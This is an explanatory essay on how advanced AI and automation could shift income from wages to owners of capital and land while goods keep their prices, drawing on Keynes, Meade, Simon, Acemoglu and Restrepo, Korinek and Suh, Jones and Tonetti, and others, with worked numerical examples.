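# Preparing for an economy where human labor loses value but scarcity remains

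## The scenario and the economic ideas behind it

Most people in rich countries live on wages. Advanced AI and robots could eventually do much of their work more cheaply than they can, and economists have begun to study who would receive the income that now goes to workers. One possible result is the *intermediate scenario*, in which output grows, most income goes to the owners of natural resources and capital (machines, buildings, chips, robots), wages matter little, and goods still have prices.

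Two conditions define the scenario: wages provide only a small share of income, and scarce things still cost money. Without the second condition, the result is post-scarcity, where nearly everything is free and it hardly matters who earns what. The scenario also excludes catastrophe, in which people lose control of the machines or the economy collapses, leaving no growing output to divide. Factories run and shops are full, but a person who owns nothing may have little to pay with. Ordinary people could end up rich or poor, depending on who owns the capital and what governments do with the income from it.

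### A village of ten

In an invented village, eight people work, one owns all the machines, and one owns the only field. The village grows 100 sacks of grain a year. The workers earn 7.5 sacks each, or 60 in total, the machine owner gets 25, and the landowner gets 15. The *labor share*, the part of total income that pays for work, is 60 percent. The *capital share* is the remaining 40 percent, which here includes income from land.

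Suppose the machines cost 250 sacks to build and never wear out, and people will invest in them only if they earn at least 8 percent a year. Then 20 of the machine owner's 25 sacks are a *normal return*, because nobody would have built the machines for less. The other 5 are *economic rent*, income above what it takes to bring something into use. She may earn this rent because she alone knows the design. All 15 of the landowner's sacks are economic rent, since the field would exist whether or not anyone paid for it.

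The *Gini coefficient* measures how unequal the ten incomes are. It is half the average gap between the incomes of two villagers drawn at random, divided by the average income. It is 0 if everyone has the same income and approaches 1 if one person in a large population has all the income. In the village it is 0.21. According to the economist Philip Trammell in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

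Better machines now raise the harvest to 400 sacks. People who say labor will "lose value" may mean any of three outcomes. In each example below, the machine owner gets three quarters of whatever does not go to wages.

| Outcome | Harvest | Wage per worker | Labor share | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new machines | 100 | 7.5 | 60% | 0.21 |
| Labor share falls, wages rise | 400 | 10 | 20% | 0.64 |
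| Wages fall | 400 | 5 | 10% | 0.75 |
| No paid work | 400 | 0 | 0% | 0.85 |

Wages can rise even as labor's share of output falls, if output grows enough. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) separates the two effects using the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily capital, in this case AI, replaces labor. When the elasticity is above 1, more AI lowers labor's share, but it lowers the real wage only when the elasticity is above about 3. In the paper's baseline, which lies between these thresholds, 10 percent more AI reduces labor's share from 53 to about 52.5 percent of output while raising the real wage. *Growth Automation and the Log Run Share* (Mookherjee and Ray, 2021) likewise describes an economy in which real wages could rise indefinitely even as machines gradually displace human labor.

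Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, takes this to the limit with a model in which AI can do every kind of work if it has enough *compute* (the chips and data centers that run it, and the calculations they perform). As compute grows without bound, labor's share of income goes to zero, but total wages never drop below their old level. To prove this, he imagines a small cross-section of the workforce withdrawing to a zone without AI and producing as people did before. Since that zone could always yield the old wages, a competitive economy must pay workers as a group at least as much outside it, though particular workers can lose. The proof also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If the zone needs land, it has to bid for it against the automated economy, and the proof fails. Restrepo expects the damage to be limited because AI would also help expand the supply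 of land and energy, but this is less reassuring for the village, which has only one field.

Wages can also fall outright. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all paid work, with robots where needed.) If automation is slow enough, people always have enough to do and wages may rise forever. If machines eventually do every task, wages collapse. They can also fall before then if automation outpaces capital accumulation, leaving too many people competing for the remaining tasks.

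Average pay can hide losses in some jobs and gains in others. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model an "extreme" path to 2030, to which they assign no probability. By the end of this path, output is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, and labor's share of income has fallen from 60 to 45 percent. Pay in office and professional jobs is 11.5 percent lower than it would be without AI, while pay in all other jobs, such as construction, is 34 percent higher.

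The disappearance of paid work is a much stronger claim than either of these. Restrepo points out that even when machines can do every job, a person who does one frees compute for something else, and that saving is worth a wage. Paid work ends only where the wage falls below what it costs to employ someone, or below what makes the job worth taking. Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement* considers a future in which human labor has no scarcity value, but the intermediate scenario does not require labor to lose all of that value. Wages are a small part of income in all three of the village's automated outcomes, including the one where every worker got a raise.

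### Why prices survive

If AI made bread, clothes and medical advice a hundred times cheaper, they would still have prices because making them would still take land, energy, materials and machine time that could be used for something else. A price reaches zero only when people can take all they want without leaving less for others.

The British economist James Meade started from the fact that a price both guides a resource to a use and sets the income of whoever sells it (Meade, 1964, *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property*). The villagers must still decide whether the field should grow grain or hold solar panels, and charging rent for it is a good way to find out which use is worth more. But the rent also makes the landowner rich. Abolishing it would remove that unfairness, but the villagers would lose a guide to how best to use the field.

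Some things are in fixed supply. Autor and Thompson mention beachfront property in Monterey, exclusive experiences, and social esteem. As people grow richer, they bid more for these things, so the prices of these things can rise while the price of bread falls.

Lower prices therefore help people only in proportion to the income they still have. A household whose income falls by 95 percent while everything it buys becomes 90 percent cheaper can afford half of what it could before. Most households get their income from work. Autor and Thompson put labor's share of value added in industrialized economies at roughly 60 percent, and write that if labor stopped being scarce, "most people would have nothing to sell." Many benefits that look separate from wages also depend on work. Public pensions often depend on a person's record of contributions from past pay, unemployment insurance covers people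 who had a job, and many Americans get health insurance from an employer.

### Where the worry came from

Keynes's *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) is the usual starting point. He warned of "technological unemployment", which arises when people find ways to save labor faster than they find new uses for it, but called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment." He predicted that within a century living standards in progressive countries would be four to eight times as high, and mankind might have solved its economic problem. People would still have to work out how to fill their leisure, and he suggested a fifteen-hour week to share the remaining work.

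Keynes recognized that some wants have no limit because people can satisfy them only by rising above their neighbors. He said much less about ownership, even though his favorite illustration of progress was a private fortune, the £40,000 that Queen Elizabeth I invested from Francis Drake's plunder of Spain. He calculated that at 3¼ percent a year it would have grown into £4 billion. Compound interest on that scale makes a country rich, but it frees people from work only if they own some of the principal.

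Meade focused on ownership. In lectures to students in Stockholm in May 1964, he described Mauritius, then a crowded sugar island where a few estate owners held most of the best land and the factories. Employing everyone productively there would require very low wages, which would leave nearly all the income to a few "sugar barons." He argued that automation could turn Britain into "a wealthy edition of Mauritius," with a handful of immensely rich owners, a few workers tending the machines, and everybody else competing for jobs as butlers, footmen and kitchen maids. He called this the Brave New Capitalists' Paradise and found it "a hideous outlook." He thought the hard question about automation was what people will do when "practically the whole of the output goes to a few property owners," and that the usual question, what they will do with their leisure, was easy.

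Meade also estimated how a falling labor share would concentrate income. By his rough estimates, the top 5 percent of people by income in Britain in 1959 received 66 percent of all income from property but only 17 percent of all earnings. With labor's share at 85 percent, they got 24 percent of total personal income. If automation cut the labor share to 75 percent and nothing else changed, they would get 29 percent. If we extend his calculation to a labor share of 10 percent, they would get about 61 percent. Meade weighed four remedies: minimum wages enforced by unions or laws, redistribution through taxes, widespread ownership of private property, and state ownership. He thought the last two deserved far more attention than economists were giving them.

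In the United States, the same fear had become a public controversy. The Ad Hoc Committee's *The Triple Revolution* (1964), a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson whose signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, was largely about the spread of automation. According to Modern Age's *To get the whole world out of bed*, the memorandum's premise was that Americans had always relied on jobs to provide everyone with an income, and that those jobs were now disappearing. The White House replied politely in April, pointing to the war on poverty. Johnson appointed a commission on automation. Officials at the time tended to see the issue as a problem of abundance, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* (2013).

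Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, thought the alarm was misplaced. As early as 1960, he expected people and machines to divide work by comparative advantage, each doing what it was relatively better at. Langlois (2002) reconstructs this reasoning in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*. In a May 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books, Simon observed that unemployment was below 4 percent after half a century of rapid technical advance. He wrote that the world's economic problems were "problems of scarcity, not of intolerable abundance." In *The Automation Bogy*, published in Dissent, he mocked those who predicted a glut, noting in passing that they had people stuffing themselves with food they could not buy because they had no jobs. He meant this as a joke about muddled opponents, but it is also a fair description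 of the intermediate scenario.

Simon had a proof behind his confidence, in a 1965 book, *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. The economist Joshua Gans retells it in Digitopoly's *an old result on automation and wages* (2019). Let a unit of output need *a* hours of labor and *b* units of capital, with a wage *w* and an interest rate *r*. Competition makes cost equal to price, which Simon sets at 1:

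*w·a* + (1 + *r*)·*b* = 1

A better technique lowers *a* or *b*. If the interest rate *r* stays the same, the wage *w* must rise until the two sides of the equation are equal again. With *a* and *b* both at 0.5 and interest at 10 percent, the wage is 0.90. Lowering *b* to 0.4 raises the wage to 1.12. Savers earn the same return as before, so workers receive the whole gain, even when the improvement is in the machines.

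This conclusion depends on that constant interest rate, and Simon himself noted that a technology requiring enough capital could make capital scarce and raise the rate. Full automation is such a technology. Suppose the example also includes a technique that needs 0.8 units of capital and no labor. At 10 percent interest, it costs 0.88 to make something worth 1, so investors bid the rate up to 25 percent, where the profit disappears. At that rate, the old technique can pay a wage of only 0.75. Building more machines does not bring the rate back down, because they need no workers and so a shortage of workers never reduces their return.

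Economists who study AI are still working on this condition. Korinek and colleagues note that in standard models, all productivity gains go to labor in the long run because people can always build more machines, but until then the machines' owners keep part of the gains as a higher return. The economist Ben Moll wrote in a comment on the Digitopoly post that he, Lukasz Rachel and Restrepo could overturn Simon's result by assuming that the supply of capital responds less than perfectly to its return. Simon's proof also has a gap around land, since labor is the only input in his economy whose supply is fixed.

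## How income moves from wages to capital

Simon's example compared techniques one at a time. To follow wages and profits as machines accumulate, economists use a production function, a formula that gives an economy's output from the capital and labor it uses. A common choice has a constant elasticity of substitution:

*Y* = [*a*·*K*^ρ + (1 − *a*)·*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labor, and *a* sets the weight on capital. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how much firms shift between capital and labor when their relative prices change. If σ is 2, a 1 percent rise in wages relative to the cost of using machines leads firms to use 2 percent more machinery per worker.

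In this example, an economy starts with one unit each of capital, labor and output, and *a* is one third. Under competition, each unit of capital or labor earns what one more unit would add to output, so capital gets a third of income and labor two thirds. Then capital grows 100-fold while labor stays the same.

| Elasticity | Output, compared with the start | Labor share | Wage, compared with the start |
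|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 99.5% | 2.2 times |
| 1 | 4.6 times | 66.7% | 4.6 times |
| 2 | 16 times | 16.7% | 4 times |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 34 times | 2.0% | unchanged |

The labor share depends on how far the rent on a machine falls, relative to the wage, as machines become plentiful. Suppose owners start out earning half as much as workers, and the number of machines per worker grows 100-fold. If the elasticity of substitution between machines and labor is 0.5, the extra machines add little without more workers, like a hundred tractors for one driver. The rent on each machine falls 10,000-fold relative to the wage, so the owners' total income falls 100-fold relative to the workers'. If the elasticity is 2, the tractors can do much of the driving themselves. The relative rent falls only 10-fold, and the owners end up earning five times as much as the workers.

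The wage never falls in this table. Extra capital cannot make workers poorer when there are only two inputs and doubling both doubles output. In the last row, workers earn exactly what they did before, although the economy is 34 times as large.

Past data put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor below 1. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Havranek, Gechert and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, and it fell to 0.3 when they corrected for publication bias and two choices of method. If the elasticity stayed below 1, adding more machines would raise labor's share of income. Income moves to capital only if machines become able to do what only people could do before. In Trammell's description of full automation, the production function itself changes until capital can produce everything people consume without labor and the elasticity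 is above 1.

### Machines take over tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, model the shift from wages to capital by treating production as a range of tasks, such as designing, weaving, dyeing and selling a shirt. Machines can do some of these tasks, and only people can do the rest. Automation adds to the tasks that machines can do.

When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, labor's share of income equals the fraction of tasks that people do. Suppose people do 60 of 100 equally important tasks and machines take over 10 of them. Labor's share drops from 60 to 50 percent, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. But the machines are cheaper, so output grows and firms want more labor for the other 50 tasks, which is the productivity effect. Total pay rises only if output grows by more than 20 percent. For that to happen with the same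 amounts of capital and labor, the machines would have to do those 10 tasks for about a sixth of what the workers cost.

Automation can be good for workers when it saves a lot of money, but it hurts them when it barely pays for itself. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the second kind "so-so technologies" and give automated customer service as an example. It replaced many people but saved little because the service was poor.

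Firms also build more machines over time, which helps workers in the tasks they still have. *Low-Skill and High-Skill Automation*, an earlier paper by Acemoglu and Restrepo, found that the productivity effect dominates in the long run if capital adjusts until the interest rate returns to its starting level, which is also Simon's condition.

Labor's share rises, however, when technology creates new tasks that people do better than machines, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. In American agriculture, labor's share of value added fell from 33 to 17 percent between about 1850 and 1870 as horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread, but in industry it rose from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890 as factories created new jobs.

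Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation reduced demand for labor in the United States by 0.48 percent a year between 1947 and 1987 by displacing workers, while new tasks increased it by 0.47 percent a year. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement rose to 0.70 percent a year and the contribution of new tasks fell to 0.35 percent. They infer these figures from changes in each industry's labor share that the prices of capital and labor do not explain, so their method would also count a fall in labor's share caused by employers gaining market power as automation.

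Whether new tasks can keep people employed as AI advances depends on what makes a task new. Korinek and Suh break jobs into much smaller pieces than occupational databases do, such as recalling a fact, reading a face, or deciding whether to try again. On this view, a new job is a new combination of old pieces. Prompt engineering, for example, combines defining a goal, writing, reading and evaluating, which people did long before chatbots. Once machines can do every piece, they can do any new job as soon as someone invents it.

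### When machines can do every task

In Restrepo's model, where compute keeps growing and can do any job, there is no permanent weak link (a task that output depends on and machines can never do). He divides work into two kinds:

- *Bottleneck work* is work that growth depends on. Output cannot keep growing unless the amount of this work also grows or its value rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, logistics, science and national security.
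- *Supplementary work* is work the economy can grow without. His examples include crafts, hospitality, customer support, and possibly academic economics.

He proves that machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. If only people did a certain kind, the limited number of people would cap the amount done while everything else grew. The value of that work would keep rising until it was worth moving compute into it, so only supplementary work can stay exclusively human.

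This changes how people and machines combine. Before, output depended on human skill multiplied by compute, so more compute made each person's work more valuable. Afterwards, output is a sum:

output = *A* × (compute + the compute it would take to replace the workers)

*A* is the output from one unit of compute. A term for supplementary work is added, but the value of that work is also limited by the cost of automating it. Each worker's economic value now equals the value of the compute their work saves.

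Suppose replacing a worker takes one unit of compute and there are 100 workers. With 100 units of compute, labor gets half of all income. With 900 units it gets 10 percent, and with 9,900 it gets 1 percent, even though the wage is the same each time.

In general, labor's share can be at most

human compute ÷ (machine compute + human compute)

where human compute is the amount needed to replace everyone. Restrepo puts the world's machine capacity at about 10^21 operations per second and estimates that a human brain performs between 10^15 and 10^18. Eight billion brains then come to between 8 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^27, which is 8,000 to 8 million times today's machine capacity. The limit on labor's share is therefore almost 100 percent today, so it rules out nothing.

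For the limit to fall to 10 percent, machines would need nine times the computing capacity of all human brains, which is 16 to 26 doublings from today's level. That would take 32 to 52 years at one doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law, or half as long at one doubling a year. Restrepo also cites an estimate that capacity could reach 10^54 in the very long run, which would put labor's share below one part in 10^26.

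The brain's compute stands in for the compute an AI would need to do the hardest part of a person's job. Better software could push that requirement well below what a brain uses, and labor's share would then fall sooner. For physical jobs, "compute" also has to include robots and the energy to run them, the supply of which may grow more slowly than that of chips.

How wages change along the way depends on whether compute or software limits AI. If AI can already do the tasks but compute is scarce, wages change gradually. Workers lose their simplest tasks and their pay dips, then they move to harder tasks and it recovers. The hardest tasks are automated last, and only after the wage has reached the cost of the compute needed to do them. Total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and software limits AI, a breakthrough can automate a task suddenly. People whose skills are still needed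 earn a large premium, but they lose it all at once when AI can do the last of their tasks.

### What comparative advantage protects

A common reply is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Someone has a comparative advantage in a job if they give up less than others do by spending time on it, even if the others are better at it. The Noahpinion post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economist Noah Smith, gives the example of a doctor. The same compute can produce $1,000 of value in a medical appointment or $2,000 in electrical engineering, while a human doctor produces only $200 in the appointment. It still makes sense for her to see the patient, because the compute is worth more in engineering.

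In the same example, her wage cannot rise above $400 an hour unless compute itself becomes more valuable. Suppose patients become rich enough to pay twice as much for medical care. Her hour is now worth $400, and compute earns $2,000 in either medicine or engineering. If patients pay any more, compute moves from engineering to medicine and holds the price of care down.

Smith argues that as society gets richer and has more to spend, the value of AI's best uses will rise without limit, and so will pay for the jobs AI leaves to people. In Restrepo's model, this happens only if knowledge keeps advancing. Without scientific progress, doubling compute eventually doubles output, and each unit of compute is worth the same as before. If AI also does science, each unit of compute becomes more productive and wages rise too.

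Labor's share of income falls toward zero even while wages rise. Output grows both because each unit of compute produces more and because there are more units, but wages grow only with output per unit. If compute grows 30 percent a year and knowledge 10 percent, wages in production grow 10 percent and output about 43 percent. Labor's share would then halve roughly every 2.6 years.

Trade theory does not rule this out. In Ricardo's classic example of two countries and two goods, at least one country specializes. If one country is big enough, it makes both goods and sets their relative price, which the small country has to accept. AI corresponds to the big country in Restrepo's model.

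Smith's argument also depends on a limit that applies to AI but not to people, such as a shortage of chips. If the limit is energy or land, which people also need, AI's owners can outbid other people for it.

### When wages fall outright

Restrepo's result that total wages stay above their old level is compatible with Korinek and Suh's finding that full automation makes wages collapse, because the two use different baselines. Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy that has no compute. Korinek and Suh measure the collapse from the peak that wages reach during partial automation, when machines do much of the work but people still have to do the rest. In their model, the wage under full automation is the same as it was before any automation.

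In the model, one unit of capital can replace one unit of labor in any automated task. Suppose there are 10 units of capital per worker. When half the tasks are automated, there are 20 units of capital for each unit of automated work and only 2 units of labor for each unit of human work, so labor is scarce and wages are high. When 95 percent of tasks are automated, there are only 10.5 units of capital for each unit of automated work, and if everyone stayed in the remaining human work, there would be 20 units of labor for each unit of it. Labor is no longer scarce, so some people go back to automated tasks, where a unit of labor earns the same as a unit of capital. Labor stops being scarce when 10/11 of tasks, or about 91 percent, are automated.

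Wages can fall suddenly. With 10 units of capital per worker and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.2, the wage rises to nearly seven times its starting level when a little over 80 percent of tasks are automated, then drops by about 85 percent before automation reaches 91 percent.

More capital postpones the fall in wages, which is why Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. In the extreme case where people build machines fast enough to keep the interest rate constant, each advance in automation raises wages until the last task is automated. Wages then drop immediately to a machine's earnings.

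When there are always some tasks left for people, the long-run outcome depends on how fast those tasks disappear. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, output eventually grows 18 percent a year if automation is fast enough, and more slowly if it is not. There are three possibilities:

| Yearly fall in the share of tasks only people can do | Wages | Labor share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 9% | Rise, and faster automation makes them rise faster | Settles at a positive level |
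| 9% to 18% | Rise more slowly than output | Falls toward zero |
| Above 18% | Fall to a machine's earnings and stay there | Falls toward zero |

The middle row is a version of the intermediate scenario in which workers keep getting raises. If the human tasks shrink by 15 percent a year, wages grow 6 percent and output 18 percent. (The proposition in the March 2024 version of the paper states that labor's share goes to one in this case, but its own growth rates imply zero.)

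These thresholds depend heavily on how productive machines are. Korinek and Suh assume that under full automation a unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year. If it produced 0.3 units, the upper threshold would be 8 percent instead of 18.

They also simulate four scenarios:

- *Business as usual.* The share of human tasks shrinks by 1 percent a year. Output and wages both grow about 2 percent a year.
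- *Full automation in 20 years.* Wages grow slightly at first and collapse before automation is complete. Output growth settles at 18 percent a year.
- *Full automation in 5 years.* Wages collapse after about three years.
- *A burst of automation.* AI automates many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains. Wages collapse, and then start to rise again around year nine, when there is enough capital to make labor scarce.

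In the last scenario, workers are poor for years because machines arrive faster than the capital that would make human work productive, and an analysis of only the long run would leave out this period.

In the two full-automation scenarios, wages end up about 64 percent below where they started. Trammell thinks nobody can calculate such a number from today's economy. Korinek and Suh fit a production function to current data, then make capital a perfect substitute for labor while holding the weight on capital fixed. Holding some other combination of parameters fixed would fit today's data equally well and could give almost any final wage. The direction of the race seems much better supported than the final wage level.

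Trammell also shows how wages can fall without a shortage of capital. Suppose goods can be made either by machines alone or by people with tools. When the machine-only method improves, investors move capital out of tools until both earn the same return. If tools earn a third of the income in the human sector and the machine-only method becomes four times as productive, the capital used alongside people shrinks to an eighth of what it was, and their wage halves. The same thing happened in Simon's example once a technique that needed no labor drove up the interest rate. Wages rise instead if the tools improve as fast as the autonomous machines.

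Compute can be especially profitable during this process. Korinek and Suh consider a sudden advance that lets AI do many tasks before there are enough chips to run it. While people and chips both do those tasks, they earn the same, and each new chip lowers the wage. Once there are enough chips to replace everyone in these tasks, wages start to recover, and the return on chips falls until it matches the return on other capital. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), workers whom AI can replace likewise earn exactly the price of AI as long as firms use both.

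Governments could in principle slow automation to protect wages. In the 20-year scenario, Korinek and Suh find that a planner who wanted the fastest wage growth would start holding back automation around year 14. Wages would then grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The economy would give up little output at first, but eventually nearly all of what it could have produced.

### When a smaller share means higher pay

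Wages can also rise while labor's share falls, as in the third row of the first table in this section, where labor's share fell to 17 percent and the wage quadrupled. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that rich countries are in this position now. The average wage equals labor's share times output per hour of work, so if automation cuts the share by 1 percent and raises output per hour by 3 percent, the wage rises by about 2 percent. They prove that, under competition and constant returns to scale, the labor share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per hour of work. More automation raises wages when labor's share is above that level and lowers them when it is below.

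They then use data for the United States from 1954 to 2019 and for eleven other countries from the mid-1990s to about 2021 to estimate that labor's share was above the wage-maximizing level in all twelve. In the United States, a 1 percent fall in labor's share goes with a 2.4 percent rise in the wage, and the falling share accounts for about 16 percent of real wage growth over the period.

The estimates have a weakness, though. When the elasticity is 1, their formula for the effect of labor's share λ on the wage reduces to

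percentage change in wage per 1 percent rise in λ = 1 − λ × ln(*k*)

where *k* is capital per hour of work. Take a labor share of 60 percent and $180 of capital per hour. The result is −2.1, so a lower labor share raises wages. But if we measure the same capital in thousands of dollars, *k* is 0.18, its logarithm is negative, and the result is +2.0. Now a lower labor share reduces wages. Nothing about the economy has changed.

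The formula describes what would happen if labor's share changed while overall productivity stayed constant, but what counts as constant depends on the units. Trammell raises a similar objection to Korinek and Suh's final wage. Like the task model, the theorem shows that wages can rise while labor's share falls, but the estimates are weak evidence that the next round of automation will raise pay.

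Autor and Kausik note that their result applies only when labor's share falls because of better technology or more capital. If it falls because firms gain market power and take more of the income as economic rent, no gain in output makes up for it, and wages fall.

### Wages below subsistence

Some economists expect wages to fall so far that people could not live on them. According to *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025), this would happen if something essential, such as land or energy, were in fixed supply and technology improved too slowly to make up for it. As machines are added, each machine and each person would then have less land or energy to work with.

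If land earns 10 percent of income and the elasticity of substitution is 1, the wage falls by about 7 percent each time the number of workers (human and artificial) and the amount of equipment both double. Ten doublings cut it in half. Korinek and Suh find a similar effect in their business-as-usual scenario when a fixed resource earns 10 percent of income. Wages peak after about 10 years, and labor stops being scarce after about 25, even though some tasks always remain for people.

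Better technology can offset this for a long time. Barnett expects AI to speed up innovation enough that wages could stay high for many years. But he doubts that innovation can go on forever, because growth of just 1 percent a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 in 30,000 years. Trammell notes that natural resources earn a small share of income today, so the effect is weak for now.

Before the Industrial Revolution, wages often fell to subsistence but could not stay below it. People who could not feed themselves died or had fewer children, so labor became scarcer and wages recovered. If machines can do any job, wages can stay below subsistence, falling as low as the cost of running a machine that does the same work.

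Suppose a machine uses *m* units of energy to do a day's work, and a person needs *h* units to live for a day, including the energy used to produce food and shelter. If energy costs *p* per unit and the hardware costs almost nothing, competition pushes the daily wage toward *m* × *p*, while a day's living costs *h* × *p*. That wage is below subsistence whenever *m* is smaller than *h*. If a machine needed 2 units and a person 20, a day's pay would buy a tenth of what the person needs to live. Cheaper energy would not close the gap, because it lowers the wage and the cost of living proportionally. More expensive hardware would raise the wage, because an employer who hires a person also saves the rent on the machine.

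Barnett thinks *m* will eventually be smaller than *h*, since people did not evolve for modern work and machines do not get tired or lose concentration. Comparative advantage would still give everyone something to do, but the pay might not cover food. The Noahpinion post accepts this possibility and compares it to what happened to horses. They kept their comparative advantage in pulling things, but once there were cars, people could use the city land and human effort that horses required more profitably for other things.

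Barnett's prediction is about wages, not living standards. People who could not earn enough to feed themselves might still live well on dividends, government payments or charity.

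## What could keep human work valuable

Wages fall to the cost of a machine only if machines can do everything that people will pay for. Economists who doubt that labor's share of income will collapse give three main reasons: a few tasks that are hard to automate may limit total output, buyers may insist on a human for some work, and technology may keep creating demand for new skills.

### Weak links

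Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links will slow the gains from AI. A restaurant with instant ovens, for example, can still serve dinner only as fast as its waiters carry plates. Jones points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive, because somebody still has to decide what to compute.

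Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model an economy where firms do each task with either people or machines, whichever is cheaper. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, at 0.3, so having plenty of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share *s* of GDP, and nothing else changes. Output then grows by a factor of

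(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of American GDP. Cognitive work, by their rough estimate, is a third.

| Elasticity between tasks | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | Infinite | Infinite |

The gains are small only if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is well below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates from 0.3 to 0.7 for the elasticity between capital and labor. The elasticity between tasks should be even lower, because those estimates also count firms moving whole tasks from people to machines. But these estimates describe an economy in which machines could not do most cognitive work.

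Weak links also affect who gets the income. When some things become very cheap but people still need the others, a growing share of spending goes to the others. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Computers' share of income in American private business, for example, rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. If AI follows the same path, its owners could end up with a small share of income in a large economy.

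Capital as a whole has not followed that path, because machines keep taking on new tasks. Jones and Tonetti fit their model to American private business from 1950 to 2023, when the share of tasks done by machines rose from about a third to about four fifths. They estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Capital's share of income reached 42 percent, but it would have fallen to almost zero if machines had improved at that pace without taking on any new tasks after 1950.

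Jones and Tonetti got their automation figures by asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken them over. If automation actually went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the machines' advantage shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The two opposing forces are plausible, but the estimates of their size are shaky.

In the long run, everything depends on the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti simulate three cases:

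- *Machines never learn a few percent of tasks.* Capital's share falls to zero, and growth slows to the rate at which people improve, which they assume is 0.5 percent a year.
- *Machines eventually learn every task.* Capital's share rises to 100 percent and growth explodes.
- *The human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.* Capital's share settles at a little over a third, close to where it is now.

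If machines keep improving at their past pace, growth looks the same in all three cases for the next 75 years, and average income in 2060 is only 13 percent above its old trend. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040. It then explodes before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

Weak links protect labor only while some essential tasks resist automation. Jones and Tonetti suggest, as examples, comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, and running a kindergarten class. But high pay for such work also gives firms a reason to automate it, and Restrepo uses this incentive to show that machines eventually do all bottleneck work. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) adds another mechanism, in which machines improve with the data they gather on the job. If tasks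 are hard to substitute for one another, firms then put more capital into the tasks where data is scarce. Automation spreads fast enough to outweigh the Baumol effect, and capital's share of income rises.

The weak link may also be land or a natural resource. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, notes that AI cannot create more of either. A shortage of copper would slow growth just as a shortage of electricians would, but the income would go to mine owners.

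Even a human weak link may not protect workers if too many of them crowd into it. Extending Jones and Tonetti's example, suppose cognitive workers, other workers and capital each earn a third of income, and machines then do all cognitive work for free. If the cognitive workers stay idle, labor's share falls from 67 to 50 percent. If they all move into the remaining jobs and do them equally well, twice as many people share the same equipment, so labor's share falls to 17 percent and average pay drops by more than 60 percent. If the equipment then doubles too, labor's share returns to 50 percent and average pay is 78 percent higher than at the start. This is the same race between automation and capital accumulation that Korinek and Suh describe.

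The share of income paid for computing is a better early sign than growth, which may look the same for decades in all three cases. The weak-link argument would be in doubt if that share kept rising as computing got cheaper, while pay in the remaining human tasks stopped growing. A few years of increase would prove little, since the share also rose during the dot-com boom and then fell. The computer figures come from a December 2024 release, so they miss most of the recent spending on AI data centers.

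### Work that people want a person to do

Some customers may want a person to do a job even when a machine could do it as well. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas calls this work the "relational sector," which includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality, live performance and crafts. He expects AI to make ordinary goods cheap and leave people with more to spend on relational work. His opening example is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas.

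The argument depends on what people buy as they get richer. A good has a high *income elasticity* if spending on it grows faster than income. Spending on food does not, which helps explain why the share of American workers who farm fell from about 40 percent in 1900 to less than 2 percent now. Imas cites estimates by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes account for more than 75 percent of such shifts between sectors, and changing prices for the rest. In the 2022 Consumer Expenditure Survey, the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the gap was much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

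Imas also reports experiments on why people might pay for human work. In one, with Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that a random group would be unable to get it. A company could create that kind of scarcity for machine-made goods too. In another experiment, with Graelin Mandel, people bid on art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 percent, but raised the value of an AI-made print by only 21 percent. Imas thinks this is because anything AI helped make seems easy to reproduce.

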